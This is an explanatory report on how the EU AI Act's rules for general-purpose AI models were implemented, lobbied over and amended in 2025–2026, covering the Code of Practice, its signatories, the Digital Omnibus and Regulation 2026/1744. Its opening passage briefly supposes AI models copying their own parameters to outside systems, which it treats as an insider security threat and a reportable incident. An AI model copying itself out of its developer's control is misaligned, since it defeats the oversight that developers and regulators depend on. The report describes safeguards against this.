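Safeguards can include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and giving access to vetted users first. Companies must also protect the model's parameters from theft. They must at least guard against insiders and against an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves to outside systems. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already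 download.

The results go into a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would change that. It includes evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by external evaluators. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, but does not have to wait for approval. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it supplies an interim version with its main reasons for accepting the risks. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

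After release, the company has to keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The deadlines run from the day it learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's parameters | 5 days |
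| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

An update is due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The deadlines for infrastructure and cyber incidents are probably shorter because a quick warning could still limit the damage.

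### Pressure on the draft Code

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code as then drafted. The letter therefore objected to how the EU would apply the model rules, not to the high-risk rules.

Companies raised more specific complaints. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomes several improvements but calls other provisions overly complex, inflexible or "beyond AI Act requirements". It argues that these provisions would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit. The concern is reasonable given how many documents the procedure involves, but it is a better argument for simplifying the Code than for delaying it.

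By June the debate had moved from the Code's content to the Act's dates. Virkkunen said that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the necessary standards and guidelines were late. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause, also citing missing standards. Their argument applied best to the high-risk rules, because companies were still waiting for the European technical standards for them. The model rules relied on the Code instead, but the Code was overdue and the duties were only weeks away, so CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include large American technology companies, could make a similar argument about them. On 26 June the group asked EU leaders to pause the Act's implementation.

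### The request for two years and the Commission's refusal

On 3 July more than 40 European chief executives published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the model rules and the high-risk rules. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and wanted time for companies to prepare and for the EU to simplify the law.

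Most of these companies use AI or build products with it, so the high-risk rules would have affected them more directly. Mistral, a model developer, was the obvious exception.

The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters. He said the dates for models (August 2025) and high-risk systems (August 2026) were legal deadlines, but confirmed that the Commission planned to simplify digital rules later in the year. That work led to the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, when the Commission reversed its position on the high-risk rules little more than four months after refusing a pause.

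The request came very late for the model rules, because the Parliament and the Council would have had 30 days to agree on an amending law. The high-risk rules were still 13 months away, which left time for another attempt.

On 9 July more than 50 civil society organisations, academics and other experts wrote to urge the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. Another group of AI experts wrote to ask for more staff at the AI Office, with 100 in its safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. The chairs endorsed those figures in a statement reproduced on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a page run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

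| Date in 2025 | Who | Position | Rules concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Negotiators of the Act | Keep risks to rights and democracy mandatory in the Code | Model rules |
| April | US government | Do not adopt the draft Code | Model rules |
| 26 June | CCIA Europe | Pause implementation | Model rules and high-risk rules |
| 3 July | European chief executives | Two-year pause | Model rules and high-risk rules |
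| 9 July | Civil society groups and academics | No delay and no reopening | The whole Act |

The negotiators' letter came more than three months before the executives' request. In it, the negotiators defended the content of the model rules when few people were openly asking to postpone them.

### The July guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on the model rules on 18 July, two weeks before the duties applied. The guidelines settled questions of scope that the Code could not, and their one-third rule for modifications removed a worry for smaller firms that fine-tune other companies' models.

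The chairs had also wanted clarity because they had drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, to give providers a quick way to contest a model's classification, and to focus enforcement on the most advanced models. The guidelines explained how to contest a classification but left the threshold unchanged.

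They also made signing the Code more attractive. The Commission would focus on whether signatories were keeping their commitments, and might take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Other providers would have to show how their own measures met the Act, and could expect more requests for information. Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the Code gives a presumption of conformity with the Act, but under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

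### Who signed

A day after the Code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then endorsed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. On 1 August the Commission announced the first signatories. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among them. A month earlier, Mistral's chief executive had asked the Commission to postpone the same rules that the Code covers. Signing was consistent with that request, since a company can want a delay and still prefer the easier way to comply if it doesn't get one.

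On 18 July, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the Code, which he said created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes his warning that this "over-reach" would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies building on the models. He also cited the concerns of the European businesses that had asked for more time.

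Kaplan had a point that the Code is more detailed than the Act. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities or a report every six months. But it does require companies to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that rejects the Code's methods still has to find others. Meta may also have had a practical difficulty that Kaplan did not give as a reason. It had released the parameters of its Llama models for anyone to download, and the Code requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by further training.

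Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. So xAI objected less to the systemic-risk commitments, which make up the longest and most demanding chapter, than to the two chapters that apply to every GPAI provider. It must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other adequate means.

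By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. The list had changed since August 2025, mostly among smaller companies. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, had joined, and several little-known firms had disappeared. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Mistral remained. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were still absent.

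The signatories have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to coordinate how they apply the Code. It first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Meta, which refused to sign the Code, signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content in summer 2026. The European Commission (2026) drew up that code for the Act's transparency rules, and it does not concern systemic risk.

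## What the November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposed for AI models

In autumn 2025, while the Commission was preparing its promised simplification of digital law, several large companies and associations asked it to change the model rules as well as the high-risk rules. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules but did not propose changing Articles 51 to 55, which define systemic-risk models and set out the duties of GPAI providers.

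### Draghi's speech and the call for evidence

In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) reviewed what the EU had done with his competitiveness report a year after its publication, and he was gloomy about most of it. He said the EU had produced three large foundation models in the previous year, against 40 from the US and 15 from China, and reported that companies wanted a "radical simplification" of the GDPR. He called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty".

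He asked the EU to pause the Act's next stage, on high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said the first rules had "landed without major complications", and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities. In 2024, he had cited the extra requirements for models above the compute threshold as an example of excessive caution.

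This fell short of endorsing the model rules, because Draghi also wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. Taken literally, that would undo much of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks before anyone has demonstrated them. But he made no specific request on this point, unlike on the high-risk rules.

The Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on the Omnibus on 16 September, the day of the speech. Virkkunen promised "less paperwork, fewer overlaps and less complex rules" in the European Commission's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EU Seeks Input on Simplifying AI Act, Cookies and Cyber Rules* (2025) reported that the Commission had only "targeted adjustments" in mind for the AI Act.

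More than 500 replies arrived. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, 36% came from business associations, 27% from companies and 9% from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). On AI, the respondents argued most about when the high-risk rules should start. Most businesses wanted more time. Some asked for a year without penalties, others for a full postponement until the technical standards were ready, and others for different dates in different industries. Almost all the NGOs opposed a delay.

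### The lobbying on the threshold

The European Commission mentioned the systemic-risk threshold in one sentence of its summary of the replies, reporting that several "large businesses or associations (especially non-European)" had asked for it to be revised and for closer alignment with international standards. The threshold does not appear in the Commission's longer list of concerns about the AI Act, in the main part of the same document.

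A similar demand also came from within the EU. That autumn, in *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, the German industry federation BDI called for at least 24 more months for the high-risk rules and a more "user oriented" Code of Practice with revised thresholds for systemic risk. If the federation meant the compute threshold, revising the Code could not change it, because it is set in Article 51 of the Act.

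Meta (2025) went further, asking for a pause in both the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act in a submission dated 14 October, the last day of the consultation. It also objected that the EU had added the model rules late in the negotiations, a complaint DigitalEurope had made in 2023. Meta had refused to sign the Code, so a pause in enforcement would have been more useful to Meta than to companies that had already committed to the Code's methods.

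Lobbyists argued that a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would increasingly cover models that had fallen behind the frontier and would miss highly capable models trained more efficiently. Raising the threshold would help only with the first problem, so some of them also wanted a process based on capabilities.

Few start-ups could afford to train a model near the systemic-risk threshold, and they had other worries. EAIF (2025), writing for European AI start-ups, began with the high-risk standards, which it did not expect to be fully available in time.

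At least one draft of the proposal seems to have circulated before publication. Fernández Hernández (2025), in *Modificacion del RIA*, tabulates a November text with a different title and a slightly different list of amended articles from the official version. That list also omits Articles 51 to 55, which contain the core model rules. If the text is a draft, the Commission had decided to leave those rules alone before it settled the final wording.

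### The proposal, provision by provision

The Commission's proposed regulation contained 33 numbered amendments to the AI Act and some changes to aviation law. The Commission called the changes technical and did not carry out an impact assessment. It expected the whole AI proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million.

The table covers all 33 amendments, grouped by subject.

| Provisions of the AI Act | What the Commission proposed | What it touches |
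|---|---|---|
| Article 56(6) | Remove its own power to give codes of practice "general validity"; publish its assessment of whether they are adequate | Model duties, indirectly |
| Article 75 | Make the AI Office the only supervisor of certain AI systems | Who enforces |
| Article 57 | Let the AI Office run an EU-level testing sandbox for those systems | Who enforces |
| Article 77 | Make authorities that protect fundamental rights request documents through market surveillance authorities | Who enforces, for AI systems |
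| Articles 4a and 10 | Allow more developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | Neither |
| Article 50(2), through Article 111(4) | Give existing generative AI systems six more months to mark their output | Neither |
| Article 50(7) | Remove the power of general validity for codes on marking | Neither |
| Articles 111(2) and 113 | Delay the high-risk rules and clarify which older systems are exempt | Neither |
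| Article 4 | Replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage it | Neither |
| Articles 1, 3, 11, 17, 63, 70, 95, 96 and 99 | Extend relief for small companies, mostly to somewhat larger ones | Neither |
| Articles 6 and 49, Annex VIII | Stop requiring registration of systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Neither |
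| Articles 2, 58, 60 and 60a | Widen real-world testing and adjust the rules for sandboxes | Neither |
| Articles 28, 29, 30 and 43, Annex XIV | Simplify the approval of bodies that certify high-risk systems | Neither |
| Articles 69 and 72 | Change how governments pay the scientific panel; replace a mandatory template for monitoring plans with guidance | Neither |

The Commission proposed no changes to Articles 51 to 55, so they do not appear in the table. It kept the definition of high-impact capabilities, the compute threshold, the notification procedure, the four systemic-risk duties and the August 2027 deadline for older models.

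The Omnibus proposed removing the Commission's power under Article 56(6) of the 2024 text to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Act does not define "general validity", but the phrase suggests a firmer legal status than the finding of adequacy that the Code had received in August 2025. The Commission wanted to give up the power because it thought it should impose uniform conditions "only where strictly necessary". The change would have made little difference to signatories. It may have mattered more to Meta, because the Commission could conceivably have used general validity to extend the Code's methods to companies that had refused to sign.

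The proposed Article 4a explicitly covers AI models, but it would give their developers an option without adding a duty. For example, a developer could process data on ethnicity or health to check a model for discrimination, provided that other data would not be enough and the developer met conditions on security and deletion.

The Commission proposed lowering the maximum fines in Article 99 for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. It did not propose changing Article 101, which sets the fines for GPAI providers. A developer of that size would therefore have faced a lower maximum fine for breaching the rules on high-risk systems, but not for breaching the rules on GPAI models.

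### The AI Office as supervisor of AI systems

The most important change for frontier developers was that the new Article 75 would have made the AI Office exclusively responsible for AI systems built on a GPAI model when the same company provides both. The 2024 Act already gave the Office some powers over such systems. The Office would also have become exclusively responsible for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act.

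Under the proposal, if OpenAI built a chatbot on its own model, for example, the AI Office would supervise both. If a recruitment firm built a tool to sort job applications on the same model, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise only the model. The AI Office would also supervise an AI assistant inside a very large online platform, regardless of who had developed the model. The national authorities for regulated products such as medical devices would continue to supervise AI systems in those products.

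For the systems it supervises, the AI Office would get the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. It could demand documents and data and, once the Commission adopted a further act on procedure, impose fines. The Commission would also have to assess some high-risk systems before they went on sale, where the Act requires an outside assessment, but Article 55 has no comparable requirement for models.

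The European Commission argued that companies would deal with one regulator instead of up to 27, and that few experts could assess these systems. Many governments had asked for more central supervision because they were struggling to hire such experts. There was also a safety argument. Some risks depend on how a company deploys a model, particularly as an agent with access to tools, and an office that tests the model is well placed to examine the product built around it.

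It was less clear whether the AI Office could manage all this. In a presentation answering governments' questions on 15 December, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission estimated that the work would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. National authorities would have needed an estimated 117 between them for the same work. The 53 posts were for the new tasks, so they did not meet experts' July request for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. If the Commission hired too few people, supervising chatbots could take staff away from work on the model rules.

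Governments also asked whether the AI Office was independent enough. The European Commission replied that the Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, and so did not have to meet the same independence requirements. That answer is rather legalistic, and the question was reasonable, since the Office is part of the Commission, which is in charge of the EU's competitiveness agenda.

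### Extra time for marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed giving systems on the market before that date until 2 February 2027 to comply, because adding marking to an existing system is harder than building it into a new one. The Commission was also still preparing the code of practice on marking.

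The amendment concerns the marking duty, which applies to systems and is outside Chapter V. It does not postpone the duties on models, which had been in force since August 2025. People often confuse the two because the amendment mentions "general-purpose AI systems" and affects many of the same companies, and because 2 August 2026 was also the date on which the Commission could start to enforce the model rules.

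| | Date under the 2024 Act | Date under the November 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of GPAI providers, including systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking by systems new to the market from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking by systems already on the market before then | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 |

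Even the marking duty kept its original starting date, as the European Commission told governments in December. A company that launched an image generator in September 2026 would have had to mark its output from the first day. A company with an older generator would have had about five more months to start marking, but no extra time to test the underlying model for systemic risks or to report serious incidents.

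### The contrast with the high-risk rules

The main postponement was in Article 113. Because the technical standards and many national authorities were late, the Commission proposed that the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring apply six months after it decided that enough support was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The rules for AI in regulated products would apply twelve months after that decision.

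The proposal also set 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates for the rules to start applying, even if the standards were still missing. The final law kept both dates.

The proposal contained no such mechanism for models. Model providers already had the Code of Practice and the July guidelines, and the Commission listed the Code among the measures that had clarified the Act's requirements. Delaying the model rules would also have suspended duties already in force, whereas the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect.

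### The reactions

The technology lobby got much of what it wanted on timing but had other complaints. In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a statement issued on the day of the proposal, CCIA Europe welcomed "more realistic timelines" but regretted that the Commission had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". It did not suggest a new figure. It also objected to copyright wording in the model rules that extends the EU's requirements beyond its borders.

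The Omnibus proposal did not raise the threshold, but the Commission could still change it by delegated act, so CCIA Europe could keep pressing for an increase whatever happened to the proposal. The group's more urgent concern was the high-risk rules, which would start in August 2026 unless the Parliament and the governments agreed on the delay first, and it urged them to act quickly. In January, CCIA Europe (2026) published eight recommendations under three headings, the first of which was realistic deadlines.

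Associations of European AI companies had somewhat different priorities. The German association KIBV (2026) reviewed each proposed amendment and supported extending help to small mid-caps, because it believed companies that had just outgrown the definition of a small business still faced the same problems with compliance, capital and growth. A successful European model developer might well be such a company, but the proposed relief did not cover the systemic-risk duties. The Omnibus also did not include the two-year pause in the model rules that Mistral had requested in July.

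Consumer and digital-rights groups objected more strongly, though mostly to other parts of the package. BEUC, the main European consumer federation, warned in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Omnibus could overturn the Act's "careful balance of interests". Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses, AI and the Amish* reports that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the whole package, which also included changes to the GDPR, the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years.

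Groups concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI had less to oppose in the text, since it left the duties on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control unchanged. More central supervision probably suited them too, if the AI Office could find the staff. They had more to fear from the procedure, because once the Commission had opened the Act to amendment, members of the Parliament and national governments could propose their own changes, including to articles the Commission had not proposed to change.

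## How Parliament and governments settled the amending law, December 2025 to July 2026

The Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Omnibus in less than eight months, which is quick for an EU law. No attempt to raise the compute threshold or delay the model duties reached the Parliament's committee report. Members proposed smaller changes that would have affected model developers, some stricter and some more lenient, but the negotiators dropped most of them.

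### The rapporteurs and their draft

In January 2026 the Parliament referred the proposal to two committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Each had a rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's position and leads its negotiations. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, was rapporteur for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, was rapporteur for LIBE. Other political groups followed the negotiations through "shadow rapporteurs".

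Neither rapporteur made frontier models a theme of the law. In the explanatory statement to the committees' report, which the European Parliament published in March, they call the postponement of the high-risk rules a central part of the AI Omnibus. They list their other changes, on AI literacy, sensitive personal data, certification bodies, cybersecurity and sandboxes, but do not mention general-purpose AI models. After the deal in May, Kokalari said it showed that "politics can move just as quickly as technology", according to the European Parliament.

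The two rapporteurs declared that their report included input from the model developers Mistral, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Black Forest Labs. They also listed The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and digital-rights groups such as Access Now. The declaration gives only names, so it does not show whether any of the companies asked for a higher threshold, but the rapporteurs did not propose one.

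Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act* reports that the first draft contained only the points on which Kokalari and McNamara could agree. Other members then tabled enough amendments to fill three batches, according to *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*, an update from the industry association European Outdoor Group. Any proposals among them to change the threshold or postpone the model duties were gone by the time the committees voted. The amendments in the committees' report follow the order of the Act's articles and go straight from Article 50, on transparency, to Article 56, on codes of practice.

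Political groups tabled further amendments before the full Parliament voted on 26 March. The transport association ERTICO describes a debate about high-risk AI and small companies, and names Virginie Joron and Jaroslav Bžoch of the Patriots among the shadow rapporteurs involved. ERTICO's account is weaker evidence, because a transport association is likely to pick out the amendments that matter to carmakers and their suppliers.

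### What the committees proposed for models

Two other committees proposed changes relevant to models. The Legal Affairs committee adopted an opinion prepared by Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, and the Culture committee adopted one prepared by Emma Rafowicz, a French Socialist. Such opinions do not bind the two lead committees.

| Proposal | Committee | Result in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 2 December 2027 for the Commission to request standards on the model duties | Legal Affairs | Dropped |
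| Keep the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" | Legal Affairs | Dropped |
| Let the AI Office and the AI Board assess codes of practice | Culture | Dropped |
| Consult other authorities when assessing codes | IMCO and LIBE | Dropped |
| Exempt AI systems and models used only within a corporate group | Legal Affairs | Dropped |
| Enforce the whole Act with the least possible burden on companies | Legal Affairs | Dropped |
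| Require the AI Office to promote innovation, competitiveness and fundamental rights | IMCO and LIBE | Dropped |
| Deny developers of systemic-risk models the lower fines for small mid-caps | IMCO and LIBE | Dropped |
| Fine companies, including model providers, that fail to help makers of high-risk systems comply | IMCO and LIBE | Kept, without naming model providers |
| Guarantee the AI Office adequate resources | IMCO and LIBE | Kept in a shorter form |
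| Let national authorities refer problems to the AI Office | Legal Affairs | Kept for AI systems |

The proposal on standards would probably have done the most to make the systemic-risk duties more precise. The Legal Affairs committee complained that the Commission had been slow to ask the European standards bodies for standards on models, and wanted a fixed date for the request. It also wanted the Commission to write "common specifications", technical requirements that stand in for missing standards, by the same date. Following either would have given companies the presumption of compliance that the Code of Practice lacks. The final law tells the Commission to request more standards, but only for the high-risk rules.

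The same committee wanted the law's preamble to state that AI agents count as AI systems under the Act. It also asked the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency to write guidance on new threats, including those from "autonomous operational capabilities". The negotiators adopted neither proposal.

The exemption for internal use, by contrast, would have put an AI model outside the Act if a company used it only within its own group and it had no effect on end-users or other people. The Act's preamble already says that the model duties do not apply to purely internal uses that leave people's rights unaffected, so the legal change may have been small. But a developer that kept a powerful model for its own research would have had a stronger argument against Commission oversight.

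Two proposals on how to enforce the Act could have mattered more in practice. The Legal Affairs committee wanted the Commission, the AI Office and national authorities to minimise burdens on companies and demand no more than was "strictly necessary". The lead committees wanted the AI Office to promote competitiveness as well as fundamental rights. They put this in Article 75, on AI systems, but worded it to cover enforcement of the whole Act. Either text would have given developers something to cite when objecting to the AI Office's demands, and the lead committees' version would also have made competitiveness part of the Office's mandate.

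The committees disagreed about codes of practice. Legal Affairs wanted to keep the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which the Commission had asked to give up. The Culture committee, which adopted its opinion by 18 votes to none with three abstentions, accepted the loss of that power but wanted the AI Office and the AI Board to assess the codes. This would have given the Board, and so national governments, a share in the decision. The Commission would still have had a role, because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The final law uses the Commission's wording of November 2025.

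### The votes and the deal

Meanwhile, the governments negotiated in the Council, where Cyprus chaired the meetings in the first half of 2026. Cyprus circulated a revised draft, the *Second Presidency compromise text* (Council of the European Union, 2026), on 12 February. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

By then the two institutions had already converged on the most urgent question, which was when the high-risk rules would start. The Parliament's negotiators preferred fixed dates to the flexible start that the Commission had proposed, and Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reports that they followed the Council's timetable. The dates concern high-risk systems, but the article refers to the obligations for "high-risk AI models", so a reader could easily have concluded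 that the EU was about to delay the rules for models.

The two lead committees approved their report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*). Eight days later the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions (the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). With these margins, the rapporteurs had little need to win more votes through concessions on other parts of the Act.

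The governments updated their position on 17 April in the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), and the negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The deal did not change the rules for models in Articles 51 to 55.

The Parliament still had to approve the deal, and two groups on the right tried to change it. The Patriots tabled three amendments and the ECR eleven. Under the Parliament's rules, members could vote on these only if they first passed a motion, also from the Patriots, to put amendments to the vote in place of the deal. If any amendment had passed, talks with the Council would have reopened less than seven weeks before the high-risk rules were due to start. On 16 June members adopted the deal without any of the 14 amendments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's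 first reading* (2026).

The European Parliament reported a final vote of 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, but opposition had grown by only 12. Most of the lost supporters seem to have abstained. The Patriots and the ECR are the most likely source of these abstentions, though the totals alone cannot prove it. The Council approved the law on 29 June without further changes.

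### The 2 August deadline

Without an amending law in force by 2 August 2026, the first high-risk rules would have started before the technical standards existed. The Parliament and the governments both wanted to avoid this, and the target was for the law to enter into force by 1 August, according to the European Outdoor Group.

The EU published the law on 24 July. An EU law normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August. The legislators shortened the wait to three days, citing the "imminent general application" of the Act, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline.

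With so little time, both sides had good reason to leave out anything they could not settle quickly. They could easily leave out a change to the threshold because the Commission could make it later by delegated act. Opponents of the model rules could not gain time by prolonging the talks, because the Commission's power to enforce those rules would begin on 2 August with or without a deal. If the talks had failed, companies would therefore have faced both sets of rules at once.

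However, the law was somewhat broader than this suggests. The negotiators added prohibitions that the Commission had not proposed, and they moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. The Parliament's committees had wanted to do the same for many other products, including medical devices, toys and lifts. The negotiators evidently had time for new subjects when enough people cared about them. The deadline would have made it hard to add a disputed change to the model rules, but it does not explain why so few members seem to have fought for one.

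### What the law changed

The result is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of model providers | Since 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
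| Commission's power to enforce the model rules | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Some powers over systems built on the same provider's model | Sole supervisor of these systems, with exceptions, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |
| Prohibited practices | Eight | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |

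The amending law barely changes the articles that matter for models. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, the definition of systemic risk in Article 3, or the August 2027 deadline for older models. It also does not change Articles 88 to 94 (the Commission's powers over model providers), Article 101 (fines for those providers), or Article 112 (future reviews of the Act). In Article 97, it restates the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, including those on the threshold, because it adds two unrelated powers to the same list.

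The amending law makes only one change to Chapter V: it removes the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, contrary to what some commentators had written.

### The AI Office's wider remit

The Commission's plan to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of some AI systems survived an attempt by the Parliament's committees to soften it. Their report removed the word "exclusively" and would have let a national authority act against a large online platform with its main establishment in that country, if the Commission had not already opened a case. Ireland would have gained most, because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. The rapporteurs declared input from several bodies, including Ireland's media regulator.

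In the final law, a national authority can only ask the AI Office to investigate a suspected infringement. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

The negotiators widened the AI Office's role so that it supervises a system and its underlying model even if two companies in the same corporate group developed them. Under the November proposal, a developer might have escaped central supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

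They also added exceptions. National authorities keep responsibility for:

- AI systems in regulated products, as the Commission had proposed;
- systems used in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

The Parliament's committees had asked for the exception for critical infrastructure. The last two appear in neither the Commission's proposal nor the committees' report, so they probably came from governments, which tend to guard their control over police and courts. None of the exceptions applies to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

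The AI Office supervises the companies that provide these systems, but usually not their customers. If a bank uses a frontier developer's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the bank.

New Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers. It can demand information, order access to a system and require a company to keep documents. It can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. If the AI Office finds an infringement, it can order changes and impose fines. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be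 up to €5 million a day.

These powers are in some ways stronger than the Commission's powers over models. For models, the Commission can demand documents, run tests, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. It has no explicit power to inspect premises or impose daily penalties, because the legislators did not amend Articles 88 to 94 or 101. So the AI Office can search a developer's Dublin office in a case about its chatbot, but not in a case that concerns only the model. The new articles allow it to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to include the model rules. An investigation of a chatbot could therefore produce evidence about the model inside it.

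For now, the AI Office has few rules to enforce with these powers, mainly the prohibitions and the transparency rules for AI-generated content. The high-risk rules will add much more work from December 2027. Some high-risk systems in its remit will need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The AI Office will be responsible for these assessments, but certification bodies will carry them out and developers will pay for them.

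The Parliament's committees had wanted the Act to guarantee the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The binding text provides only for "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure. The preamble refers to permanent staff but gives no number. This is a weak safeguard, since the Commission had estimated that the new supervision would need 53 full-time posts.

### Smaller changes for model developers

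A few changes outside Chapter V also affect companies that develop models. The most practical is to Article 25(4), which now expressly includes suppliers of AI models among those that must agree in writing to give makers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need. The exemption for open-source components does not cover GPAI models.

The law also adds fines for breaching this duty. The Parliament's committees had named providers of GPAI models in the provision on fines, but the final text refers to "providers and operators". That wording probably still covers GPAI model providers, since the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop GPAI models. The duty is part of the high-risk rules, so it will not apply before December 2027.

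The amending law lowers the maximum fines for small mid-caps. For most infringements by other large companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, it is now the lower of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €100 million can be fined at most €3 million. The Parliament's committees wanted to exclude developers of systemic-risk models from this relief, but the final law does not exclude them. The exclusion would have had a limited effect, because the relief does not cover fines for breaching the model rules.

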